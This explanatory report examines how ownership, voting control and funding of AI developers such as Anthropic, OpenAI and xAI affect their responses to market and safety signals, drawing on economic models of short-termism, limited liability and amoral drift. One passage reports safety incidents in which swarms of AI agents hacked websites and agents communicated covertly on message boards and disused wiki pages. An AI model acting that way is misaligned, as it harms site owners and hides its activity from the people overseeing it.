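# How ownership and funding shape AI developers' responses to market and safety signals

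## Who owns the leading AI developers, and what signals do they receive?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train large AI models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and sell access to them. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of the largest developers, postponed its plan to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety as the reason. Anthropic, the maker of Claude and also one of the largest developers, sold shares to the public that November.

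Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down in the same week that Sam Altman announced the delay of OpenAI's IPO, but Anthropic kept to its own plans for a share sale, as Business Today reported in *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*. This makes it hard to call one company cautious and the other bold. Whether a company is publicly listed is only one fact about its ownership, and ownership is only one influence on how its managers respond to bad news.

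### Shares, loans and votes

Tarn, an invented company, has two founders who hold all of its 800 shares and need money to rent chips. An investment fund buys equity in Tarn, paying $20 million for 200 new shares. The fund now owns a fifth of Tarn and receives a fifth of whatever Tarn pays out to its shareholders, but it cannot ask for its money back if the model fails. Tarn then takes on debt by borrowing $10 million from a bank at 8% interest. It owes the bank $800,000 a year in interest and must repay the $10 million on a fixed date, whether or not the model sells. The bank earns nothing extra if the model sells well. If Tarn goes bankrupt, its lenders collect before its shareholders get anything.

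A convertible note is a loan that the lender can choose to exchange for shares. Suppose a cloud-computing company lends Tarn $5 million on a note that converts into 50 shares at $100,000 each. If the share price rises to $300,000, the lender converts and holds shares worth $15 million. If it falls to $40,000, the shares would be worth only $2 million, so the lender keeps the note and claims its $5 million. Amazon and Google funded Anthropic partly with such notes. Their notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026); the public paid $83 a share.

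So far Tarn is a private company, owned by its founders and a fund, and nobody can buy its shares on an exchange. Suppose it sells 3,000 new shares on a stock exchange. It is then a listed company, which newspapers usually call a "public company", although the state doesn't own it. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares, the shares have a price every trading day, and Tarn must publish its accounts and its main risks. If a ministry had bought the company instead, Tarn would be government-owned. A state can also take a small stake and let others run the company. For example, GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

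A share normally carries a claim on profits (a cash-flow right) and a say in electing directors (a voting right). Companies can separate the two. Before the listing, Tarn's founders swap their 800 shares for shares with ten votes each. After it, they own 800 of 4,000 shares, so they get 20% of the profits but cast 8,000 of 11,200 votes, or 71%. This arrangement is common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. The proportion among all new listings was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

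Control is the power to choose and remove the directors, who in turn hire and fire the chief executive. It usually belongs to whoever holds most of the votes, but a company can arrange otherwise. Tarn's founders could give a charity a single share with no claim on profits and the sole right to elect three of the five directors. Their own 71% would then decide only the other two seats. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar arrangements. A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that a nonprofit foundation appoints the entire board of the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the foundation held a 26% stake after a restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft held slightly more, about 27%, but appointed no directors.

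### Market signals and safety signals

A market signal is information about a company's commercial prospects, such as a change in its share price, its sales or the interest rate lenders demand, or a rival's release of a new model. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been looking for ways to use Anthropic's models less as it develops its own, which is a negative market signal for Anthropic.

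A safety signal is information that a product or practice may cause harm, such as an incident, a failed test, a staff warning, a lawsuit or a regulator's finding. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) lists several that reached the developers shortly before OpenAI postponed going public. Swarms of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked websites including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Agents had also communicated covertly with each other on message boards and disused wiki pages. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

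Market signals tend to arrive as numbers that represent gains or losses for investors. Each $1 move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, so Amazon's managers will notice such moves without prompting. Private companies get price signals less often and less publicly. OpenAI set out in the autumn of 2026 to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by early November it had closed on $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. The public learned this from *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), in which Reuters quoted unnamed investors and one other unnamed source.

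Safety signals rarely have a monetary value attached. Many start inside the company, where only a few employees can see them, and they are often ambiguous. A test may show that a model can do something dangerous in a laboratory without showing whether it ever would outside one. A single event can also produce both a safety signal and a market signal. If an AI agent breaks into a customer's system, the developer receives a safety signal that day, and a market signal the following month if the customer leaves.

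This makes it hard for an outsider to tell which signal a company has responded to, as with OpenAI's postponement. Ma notes that the *New York Times* reported in June, well before Altman spoke of safety, that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. According to the newspaper, a top consideration was the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled.

Responsiveness is how much a company changes its investment, releases or precautions when a signal changes. It is different from how careful the company is on average. For example, one developer might hold back every new model for three months whatever its tests find, while a rival releases at once after a clean test and waits six months after a failed one. If one test in ten fails, the rival's average delay is 0.6 months. The first developer is then five times as cautious by average delay, but its responsiveness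 to test results is zero. Which of them is safer depends mostly on whether the tests catch the dangerous models.

### From signal to action

A company responds to a signal only if the signal reaches someone, that person believes it, someone weighs it against the downsides of acting, and someone with the power to act does so. If any step fails, nothing changes. For example, a board with full legal power to stop a release can't act on a test result that nobody reports to it. The weakest step therefore matters far more than the others. Suppose three of the steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fourth succeeds 10% of the time, all independently. A warning then leads to action about 7% of the time, and making the three stronger steps perfect would raise that only to 10%.

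Ownership affects who learns what about an AI developer. A listed company must report to its shareholders on a fixed timetable, whereas a private one "doesn't have to constantly report to shareholders", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*. When Anthropic listed, it had to disclose about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Disclosure rules do less for safety signals, because they cover what matters to investors, and a worrying test result may not seem to matter to investors until it is too late. Managers can voluntarily open other channels. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, on the same level as employees.

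Owners probably matter least to whether people believe a warning, though employees who hold a lot of stock have a reason to doubt news that would hurt its price. The choice of directors can help here. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the members of the company's trust as "financially disinterested", with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The directors they choose should, in principle, understand a technical warning and have less reason to dismiss it.

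Owners and funders strongly influence how a developer weighs a warning against the cost of acting on it. Delaying a model costs shareholders sales, while much of the harm that the delay prevents would have fallen on other people. How much the lost sales matter depends on who is deciding and what they own. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and Lichtenberg reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The founders therefore bear about ten cents of every dollar that a delay costs shareholders, or about two cents once they have kept the pledge. This leaves them freer than a sole owner to be cautious and to gamble with other shareholders' money. Their 10% stake is still a large sum, worth nearly $150 billion.

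Funders can influence how a developer weighs market and safety signals without holding any votes. When Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in early 2026, it paid $15 billion initially and made the other $35 billion subject to conditions, Verdict reported in *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. OpenAI's managers are likely to keep those conditions in mind while they wait for the rest of the money.

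Someone also has to be able to act on a warning. At OpenAI, the foundation can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring. By contrast, Musk holds more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026, so few others could act on a warning that he rejects. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* describes a rule against lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, and an arbitration requirement that prevents investors from joining in a class action. Musk once said that at Tesla, his car company, he wanted "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", but he has that much control at SpaceX. It would also let him stop a dangerous project overnight without persuading any outside investors,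 if he believed the warning.

### Twelve developers

The entries below describe the six developers with American parent companies as of December 2026, and the five Chinese developers and the French developer Mistral as of early 2026.

| Developer | Listed or private | Who holds most votes | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed (Nasdaq, November 2026) | Seven founders, 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects four of seven directors | Sales of shares and convertible notes, then customers |
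| OpenAI | Private | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board | Private share sales |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half | Alphabet's advertising and cloud revenue |
| Meta | Listed | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% | Advertising revenue |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed (June 2026) | Elon Musk, over 80% | SpaceX's share sales and borrowing, then its Starlink satellite internet service |
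| Microsoft | Listed | Nobody; many investment funds hold small stakes | Software and cloud revenue |
| Alibaba | Listed (New York and Hong Kong) | No majority holder; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Online retail and cloud revenue |
| DeepSeek | Private | Founder Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer, the founder's hedge fund |
| Moonshot | Private | Undisclosed | Venture capital, Alibaba and other technology companies |
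| Zhipu | Listed (Hong Kong, January 2026) | Founders and their allies hold the largest bloc, short of half | Share sales, including to Chinese state-backed funds |
| MiniMax | Listed (Hong Kong, January 2026) | Founder Yan Junjie has the largest bloc, through shares with extra votes | Share sales |
| Mistral | Private | Undisclosed; ASML, a maker of chip equipment, held about 11% of the shares in 2025 | Private share sales |

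The question of whether a developer is "private or public" combines three questions: whether its shares trade on an exchange, who can replace its managers, and where its next funding comes from. Eight of these twelve developers are listed or belong to a listed company, but only Microsoft's outside shareholders clearly have the votes to remove the board. Mint notes that Google and Facebook (now Meta) both gave their founders shares with extra votes before listing, and SpaceX did the same on a larger scale. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) puts Musk's expected share of the votes at 83.6% after the company sells more than half a billion shares. Private companies are not always controlled by a founder. Altman co-founded OpenAI and runs it, but Transformer wrote in October 2025 that he was reportedly taking no equity in the new company, and the foundation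 can replace the board above him.

Listed developers are not always better funded than private ones. Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in its private round of March 2026, more than the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised from the largest stock market listing in history and the private sale alongside it. Zhipu and MiniMax each raised well under $1 billion when they listed. Axios' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI want to go public* (2026) called private money deep but "not bottomless", and OpenAI's autumn round, with $11 billion of the $30 billion it hoped for, suggests that this was right.

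Some developers barely need outside investors. Microsoft had revenue of $92.3 billion and a profit of $36.6 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). DeepSeek, a much smaller private company, also had little need for outside investors while its founder's hedge fund paid its bills. SpaceX has a profitable satellite business but still depended on investors and lenders in 2025, when its operations brought in $6.8 billion of cash, its financing brought in $26.4 billion, and it spent $19.6 billion on investment.

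The distinction between listed and private developers is also less sharp than the table makes it look. OpenAI raised about $3 billion of its March round from individual investors, through banks. Microsoft shareholders indirectly own a small part of OpenAI, since Microsoft still held about 24% of it in September 2026. In the quarter that ended that month, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue came from OpenAI. Bad news about a private developer can therefore lower the share price of a listed one.

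Anthropic's listing gave it a daily share price and a new source of money but left control with the founders and the trust. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning to prospective buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. They can still sell, and their sales will affect the share price.

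## Why would ownership or funding change how a company responds?

A share price may change how managers run a company, even when its ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. Economists have found this and several other ways ownership and funding could change a company's decisions. Owners may stand to lose less than the harm they cause. Listing on a stock exchange can make funding cheaper and spread the risk among many investors. It can also weaken the owners' social aims, and it exposes the company to more publicity. These mechanisms don't all push decisions in the same direction, and some have little to do with whether the company is listed.

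### Short-termism

Short-termism means giving up long-run value to improve current earnings or the current share price. Executives have long complained that the stock market forces them into it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers who care about the share price can have reason to cut useful spending to make this year's profit look better, even when investors aren't fooled. Many economists had dismissed the executives' complaint because they assumed that such cuts wouldn't raise the share price unless investors were fooled, so managers wouldn't make them.

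In Stein's model, a company's earnings are partly lasting and partly luck, and investors see only the total, which they use to forecast future earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings in ways outsiders can't see, such as neglecting customers, but this lowers next year's earnings. Managers care about today's share price as well as the long run, perhaps because they plan to sell some of their own shares, fear a takeover or will soon need to issue new shares.

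If investors expected no such cuts, they would take high earnings at face value, and cutting would raise the share price. Investors therefore expect cuts and mark the company down for them, even if its manager refuses to cut. So managers cut, which doesn't fool investors, and the company is worth less than if managers could credibly promise to leave useful spending alone. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

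The size of the distortion depends on three numbers: the weight w that the manager puts on today's price, the annual return r that shareholders require, and the weight a that investors give to current earnings when they forecast later ones. The manager rejects any hidden investment that returns less than (1 + r) ÷ (1 − w) × (1 + wa ÷ r) − 1. If w is zero, this threshold equals r, as it should. If w is 0.2, a is 0.1 and r is 10%, the threshold is 65%.

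Safety work is often a hidden investment of this kind. Suppose a safety test lowers a company's earnings by 10 this year but saves it 15 later by preventing an incident, a long-run gain of 5. The manager gives a weight of 0.2 to today's share price and 0.8 to long-run value. Investors see the lower earnings but not the test, and the company's market value falls by m for each unit of lost earnings. The manager weighs a gain of 0.8 × 5 = 4 against a loss of 0.2 × 10m = 2m, and runs the test only if m is below 2. If investors think the drop in earnings is a one-off, m is about 1 and the manager runs the test. If they expect the drop to recur every year and require a 10% return, m is about 10 and the manager cancels it.

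The same manager may also ignore a warning. Suppose new evidence raises the test's expected saving from 8 to 15. An owner with no interest in the share price runs the test whenever it would save more than 10, so the new evidence leads the owner to run it. If m is 4, the manager runs the test only when it would save more than 20, so the manager still doesn't run it.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, extended a related model by the economist Bengt Holmström. In their version, the problem remains even when investors can see exactly how much a company invests, as long as they don't know how much it should invest. The model assumes that private companies face less short-term pressure, since their owners often run them or watch them closely and can't easily sell. It predicts that listed companies will invest less than private ones and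 respond less when their opportunities improve. Asker and colleagues also expect this difference to vanish where share prices don't react to earnings news, as measured by the earnings response coefficient, whereas in Stein's formula it only shrinks. When *a* is zero, the manager above still demands 37.5%, because they collect this year's profit on shares they are about to sell, while the buyer bears next year's loss.

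Stein expected young companies to feel less of this pressure because their current earnings reveal little about their future. A money manager told him that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." AI developers that still lose money may also feel less pressure, although investors who watch revenue growth instead could tempt them to inflate that. Staying private doesn't remove the pressure, since a company that must soon sell more shares, like OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, cares about their price whether it sells them publicly or privately. A company with enough cash to pay for its own investments is better protected.

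A rich parent company may therefore shield its AI laboratory, but Stein also saw a danger in combining the two. Investors watch a mature company's earnings closely, so its managers may cut research spending to raise them. He described how Analog Devices, a listed chip maker, had avoided this by funding outside high-tech firms, whose losses didn't count against its own earnings. A 1985 change in accounting rules made those losses count, and the company's annual investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research spending kept growing. One company's experience can't show that the accounting change caused the drop, and Stein called for a broader study.

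The economist Michael Jensen, by contrast, thought that stock market pressure stopped managers from spending shareholders' money on pet projects, and that their complaints about it were self-serving. He also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce investments, which suggested to him that managers had no reason to cut investment. Stein replied that if managers approve only outstanding projects, investors will welcome the ones they approve. He accepted that pressure could remove waste, but doubted that it would remove only waste, because managers know things about their projects that investors don't. Safety research is especially exposed to this problem because an outsider can't easily tell whether a large safety team is a pet project or a good investment, at least until something goes wrong.

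### Limited liability and borrowed money

Shareholders in both listed and private companies can lose the money they put in, but nobody can make them pay the company's remaining debts. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, pointed out that limited liability moves risk to other people without removing it. They asked why entrepreneurs don't put in $10,000 of their own and borrow $100 million. Lenders would refuse, because an owner who keeps most of the gains while lenders bear most of the losses has a strong incentive to gamble, a problem economists call risk-shifting.

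Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or setting conditions on how the company uses the money, but the people an accident might harm usually can't. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses companies that can't pay for all the harm they might do. An owner with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million of assets might therefore spend too little on safely running a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

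Suppose an AI developer has assets of 100. It can release a model now and earn 30, with a 5% chance that the model causes harm of 1,000, or it can wait and earn nothing. Owners liable for all the harm would expect to have 100 + 30 − 50 = 80 if they released, so they would wait and keep their 100. Owners with limited liability have a 95% chance of 130 and a 5% chance of nothing, so they release because they expect 123.5, a gain of 23.5. The people at risk can expect to lose 43.5, even though the company would pay them everything it has if the harm occurred.

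If the company also owes 80 to lenders, waiting leaves its owners with 20. Releasing gives them a 95% chance of 50, or 47.5 on average. Debt therefore makes releasing more attractive to the owners, raising their average gain from 23.5 to 27.5. The extra 4 comes from the lenders if the victims are paid first out of the company's assets, and from the victims if the lenders are paid first.

Limited liability also makes owners less responsive to bad news. Owners who were liable for everything would release only if the chance of harm were below 3%. With limited liability, they would release at up to about 23%, and with the debt as well, at up to 60%. A test that raised the estimated chance from 2% to 15% would therefore stop only the fully liable owners. Evidence that the harm would be ten times as large would make no difference to owners with limited liability, since they already stand to lose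 their whole stake in the company.

Being publicly listed doesn't change this calculation, but the company's wealth does. A company with assets of 2,000 could pay for the harm in full. It would expect to have 1,980 if it released and 2,000 if it waited, so it would wait. For harms of this size, a rich company such as Microsoft has stronger reasons to heed a warning than a start-up with little to lose. If the possible harm is much larger than even Microsoft could pay for, this difference shrinks.

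Liability law can also change a company's incentives. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, so taking care makes payment less likely but doesn't rule it out. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that a negligence rule can lead a company to take proper care even when its assets are smaller than the harm, because taking that care frees it from liability altogether.

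Insurance is a limited solution because the companies that most need it have the least reason to buy it. If the owner with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on others. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may improve decisions but can also keep out companies with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care only if insurers can observe how careful a company is, which would be hard for an insurer that couldn't inspect an AI developer's tests.

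### Cheap capital and shared risk

Selling shares to many people spreads risk, which can make a company bolder. Suppose a founder with a fortune of 50 can put 40 into a project that has an even chance of paying 100 or nothing. She would end up with 110 or 10. If halving her fortune would hurt her as much as doubling it would please her, she would value that gamble the same as having about 33 for certain, so she keeps her 50. A thousand investors who each put in 0.04 would gain 0.06 or lose 0.04. Either result would hardly affect their lives, and on average they come out ahead, so they will fund the project.

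Investors who hold small pieces of many companies therefore accept a lower return on each, so companies that can sell shares to them pay less for capital. A project that returns 15% is worth doing if capital costs 10% but not if it costs 20%. This mechanism predicts that listed companies will respond more strongly than private ones to good opportunities, the reverse of what short-termism predicts. Asker and colleagues expected short-termism to matter more, but they still counted cheaper finance and wider risk-sharing among the benefits of listing.

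Funding also gives some companies more reason than others to watch their own share price. When the price falls, raising money becomes more expensive for a company that sells shares to pay for its investments, and it may have to cut back. A company that pays for them from its own profits can keep investing.

The effect of ownership and funding on safety decisions is unclear. Cheaper capital makes it less expensive to wait. If a developer has spent 1,000 on a model, a six-month delay costs it about 50 in financing when capital costs 10% a year, and about 100 when it costs 20%. On the other hand, an investor with a thousand holdings loses little if one fails. *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Faccio, Marchica and Mura) found that European firms made riskier investments when their controlling shareholders were diversified. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company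 has more reason to act on a warning about a threat to its survival, but this incentive doesn't extend to harm that falls entirely on outsiders.

In the model in Shah and Thakor's *Private versus Public Ownership*, owners prefer to sell shares to the public when the company's own risk is high and they are either sufficiently nervous or sufficiently optimistic about it. If so, listed companies already differed from private ones before they listed, and a difference in their behaviour afterwards might reflect that rather than the listing itself.

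### Amoral drift

The owners described so far have cared only about money, but many people will pay extra for an electric car or a free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, asked why the same people wouldn't want the companies they own to show similar concern. In their model, a company can operate cleanly and earn 100, or operate dirtily, earn 150 and do 60 of damage to outsiders. The clean choice is better for society, since 150 − 60 is 90. Each shareholder gives harm to others a weight between zero and one, but only in decisions for which they feel responsible. A voting shareholder will choose clean if 60 times that weight exceeds the 50 of lost profit, which requires a weight above five-sixths.

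Suppose the company is clean, so the stock market values it at 100. A buyer who cares only about money offers 120 for the shares and announces that if a majority accept, the rest will have to sell for 110. A shareholder who expects the bid to fail can sell for 120 and buy the shares back for 100. One who expects it to succeed will also sell, because 120 is more than 110. Each holds so few shares that their choice almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for it. They all sell, and the buyer turns the company dirty, even if most of them would have voted against it.

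Nobody has a similar reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because the buyer would pay 150 for something that would then be worth 100. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift and conclude that listed companies will give much less weight than private ones to the harm they cause. Drift also weakens the response to safety signals. If new evidence raised the damage from 60 to 200, shareholders would need to give that damage a weight of only a quarter to vote for clean, and many more of them would do so. The buyer in the example wouldn't switch to clean, however great the damage, unless the damage began to reduce profits.

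Hart and Zingales accepted that takeovers of this kind are now rare in the United States. Legal decisions have made it hard for bidders to offer late sellers much less than early ones, and a defence called a poison pill in effect forces an unwelcome bidder to win a vote. They thought some drift remains because boards and fund managers wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise profit. For example, Martin Shkreli cited such a duty when his company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales argued that he could safely have refused to raise it by arguing that the increase would ruin the company's reputation.

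A founder who worries about drift can keep shares with extra votes, write a social mission into the company's charter, or place a large block of shares with a charitable foundation, as the brewer Carlsberg did. AI developers have tried versions of all three. Hart and Zingales doubted most such devices because courts leave boards so much discretion that shareholders could seldom enforce a mission, and because a board that nobody can remove may protect incompetent managers as well as ethical ones. They preferred to let shareholders vote on policy.

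Friedman (1970), in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*, argued that managers should not use a company to pursue social aims. An executive is the owners' employee and should run the company as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Executives who spend company money on other aims are in effect taxing shareholders, customers or staff without having been elected, and they may not know how to solve the social problem. Shareholders who want to do good can use their own money. Friedman had no objection to a sole proprietor who gives up profit for a cause, since "he is spending his own money". On his account, too, a founder who owns a whole company is free to do things that a hired manager is not.

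Hart and Zingales agreed with Friedman that managers should serve the owners, but argued that owners care about more than money. The dispute is largely about whether shareholders can use the extra profit to undo the harm that earned it. When the social aim is a charitable gift, shareholders can give the money themselves just as effectively as the company can, so Hart and Zingales's model supports Friedman's conclusion. Other harms are much harder to undo. Their example was Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines that gunmen have used in mass killings. Shareholders who dislike this could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but that may achieve less than ending the sales. Releasing a dangerous AI model is closer to selling the magazines, since shareholders can't use their dividends to recall a model that criminals have already copied.

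Friedman would have left such harms to governments. This works if governments act in time, but Hart and Zingales doubted that politics was efficient enough, and noted that some duties are hard to write into a rule. Friedman also thought that executives often used talk of social responsibility to disguise decisions they had made for other reasons. This is harder to dismiss, and Hart and Zingales conceded that it was a legitimate worry.

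Shareholders don't always push for profit. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, including demands that may reduce a company's market value. But these shareholders can force a change only if they have enough votes, and at Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic they can easily be outvoted.

### Disclosure and scrutiny

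Publicity may make listed companies more careful than private ones. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, noted that listed American companies must disclose large fines from the Environmental Protection Agency, which could damage their reputations. They also gave reasons why private owners might focus more narrowly on profit. Some have no other source of wealth, and private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later, reward managers for a high sale price. But in their data, private companies without private equity backing emitted less greenhouse gas than listed ones, so publicity isn't always enough to make listed companies more careful.

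Publicity turns a safety signal into a market signal. Suppose an incident costs a developer $5 million to clean up, and customers worth $20 million to it will leave if they find out. A listed company that must report the incident loses $25 million. A private company with an even chance of keeping it quiet loses $15 million on average. If preventing the incident would cost $18 million, only the listed company will pay for it.

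Disclosure can also reduce short-termism. If a company reports its spending on safety tests separately, investors can see why its earnings fell, and its share price may drop less. Stein noted that accountants already report research spending separately, but thought no rule could identify every kind of long-term investment.

Scrutiny has less effect on the largest companies, where a fine that would alarm a smaller company's investors may be too small to report. Scrutiny could also discourage testing. A company that finds a serious fault may have to disclose it, or its test results may be used against it in court, so managers may prefer not to look. Disclosure therefore probably makes listed companies respond more to incidents that outsiders would hear about, but may make some of them less eager to look for problems themselves.

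### What a race does

Suppose five developers are racing, and each can delay a release at a cost of 10. Each delay is worth 4 to each of the five, because it makes an accident that would discredit the whole industry less likely. A developer that delays alone loses 6, whether its owner is a founder, a pension fund or a government, because it bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals. If all five delay, each pays 10, receives 20 and ends up 10 better off.

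Some people conclude that competition leaves ownership little influence. Friedman warned that customers and staff could desert a scrupulous company for a less scrupulous one, and an AI developer's investors and chip suppliers could do the same. A developer that gives up too much revenue can't pay for its next model, so the developers left at the frontier would behave much alike, whatever their founders intended. Jensen and Meckling quote the economist Oliver Williamson, who wrote that companies that persistently depart from maximising profit become extinct.

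But Williamson was describing markets with many competitors and easy entry, and added that companies have more choice where competition is weaker. Few developers can afford to train the most advanced models. Jensen and Meckling separately objected that competition doesn't discipline every company, because a company with a handicap will survive if its rivals' handicaps are at least as large. An ethical developer might therefore last for years despite its extra costs if its rivals waste at least as much money.

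The owners also decide how much profit the company may give up. Suppose the delay also spares the public an expected harm of 60. An owner who gives that harm a weight of 0.2 counts it as 12, adds the 4 that the company gains, and delays, because 16 is more than the cost of 10. Any weight above 0.1 is enough. Owners who give the harm no weight will not delay alone. An owner who wants to delay for the public's sake needs enough votes to insist on it and enough money to survive the loss, so a controlling founder with a profitable business has more freedom than one who must soon raise money.

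Even a concerned owner may see no point in delaying if a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway. If the delay then spares the public only 5, it is worth at most 9 even to an owner who cares as much about the public as about profit. Hart and Zingales raised this problem for a market with two companies. If one chooses the clean technology, it may lose all its customers to a dirty rival that does more damage than it would have done. They left open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. Such an owner does better by persuading rivals to delay too, so even the most cautious owner has reason to prefer an agreement or a law to delaying alone.

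Competition can sometimes reduce the profit a company gives up by showing restraint. Hart and Zingales imagined a company in a crowded market that can make ten units, at a cost of 6 each with a dirty technology or 8 with a clean one. At a price of 10, the dirty technology earns 40 and the clean one 20, so choosing the clean one means giving up 20. If competition pushes the price down to 7, the dirty technology earns 10 and a clean company would have to close, so refusing to use the dirty technology means giving up only 10. They warned that managers and workers may care most about keeping the company alive, and that shareholders who have become poorer may care less about ethics. Still, the example suggests that a race is hardest to leave when the winner expects enormous profits.

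Investors who own shares in several rivals have less reason to want one to beat another. Hart and Zingales noted that if managers served such investors, companies would avoid some failures to coordinate, but might also exploit their joint power over customers. Amazon, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If all the developers delayed, Amazon might lose less than an investor in only one developer would lose if that developer delayed alone. But Amazon also earns money by selling them computing power.

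### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms conflict most sharply on whether a stock market listing makes companies respond more or less to good opportunities and whether it makes them more careful.

| Mechanism | Strongest when | Response to market signals | Response to safety signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-termism | Managers care about today's share price, and the price reacts strongly to earnings | Listed companies respond more to pressure on current earnings and less to long-term opportunities | Listed companies respond less if precautions cost money now and investors can't see the benefit |
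| Limited liability and risk-shifting | Possible harm far exceeds the company's assets, or debt is heavy | Companies with little to lose respond more to the chance of a large gain | The same companies respond less, and ignore any harm beyond what they can pay |
| Cheap capital and shared risk | Owners hold many investments, or the company needs new money | Listed companies respond more to good opportunities; those that must sell shares also respond more to their own share price | Unclear: delay costs less, but diversified owners worry less about the company's survival |
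| Amoral drift | Many small shareholders own the company and can't vote on its policies | Listed companies respond more to chances to raise profit at others' expense | Listed companies respond less to harm that falls on outsiders |
| Disclosure and scrutiny | Companies must report problems, and customers or investors punish them | Listed companies' results are public, so poor ones draw a quicker reaction | Listed companies respond more to incidents that will become public, but may look less hard for hidden faults |
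| Race between developers | Rivals will release soon, and a delay by one company prevents little harm | All companies respond strongly to rivals' releases | All companies respond less, except where the owners have the votes and money to accept a loss |

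## Do listed or private companies respond more to investment opportunities?

Short-termism would make listed companies respond less than private ones when their investment opportunities improve, while cheaper capital would make them respond more. Economists have tested both predictions on American companies, and the results differ by industry. Private companies were about four times as responsive as listed ones in a sample covering most industries, but less than half as responsive among natural gas producers.

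### How economists measure the response

Economists measure responsiveness as the slope of a line that plots a company's investment against its opportunities. A steeper slope means investment rises more when opportunities improve.

Investment is fairly easy to measure, but investment opportunities are not. For listed companies, economists often use Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the book value of its assets. A high Q suggests that investors think a dollar spent by the company will be worth more than a dollar. Private companies have no share price, so researchers use their sales growth instead, or study an industry where the price of the product shows how good the opportunities are.

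A poor measure of investment opportunities can make listed and private companies seem to respond differently when they don't. If sales growth is a worse guide to the prospects of listed companies than to those of private ones, listed companies' investment will follow it only loosely, and they will look unresponsive even if their managers react well to the opportunities they see. Studies that rely on one measure are therefore less convincing than studies that get the same answer from several.

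### Across most industries, private companies responded more

Asker and colleagues studied about 410,000 sets of annual accounts from 99,040 private companies between 2001 and 2011. The data came from Sageworks, a firm that collects accounts from accountants. Most of the companies were small, with average assets of $13.5 million, compared with $2.9 billion for listed companies. Asker and colleagues therefore paired each listed company with the private company closest to it in size in the same industry, and dropped the pair if one company had at least twice the assets of the other. This left 11,372 sets of accounts on each side, mostly from large private companies and small listed ones.

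They then estimated an equation of this form:

investment ÷ assets = company's own average + *b* × sales growth + *d* × sales growth (listed companies only) + other terms

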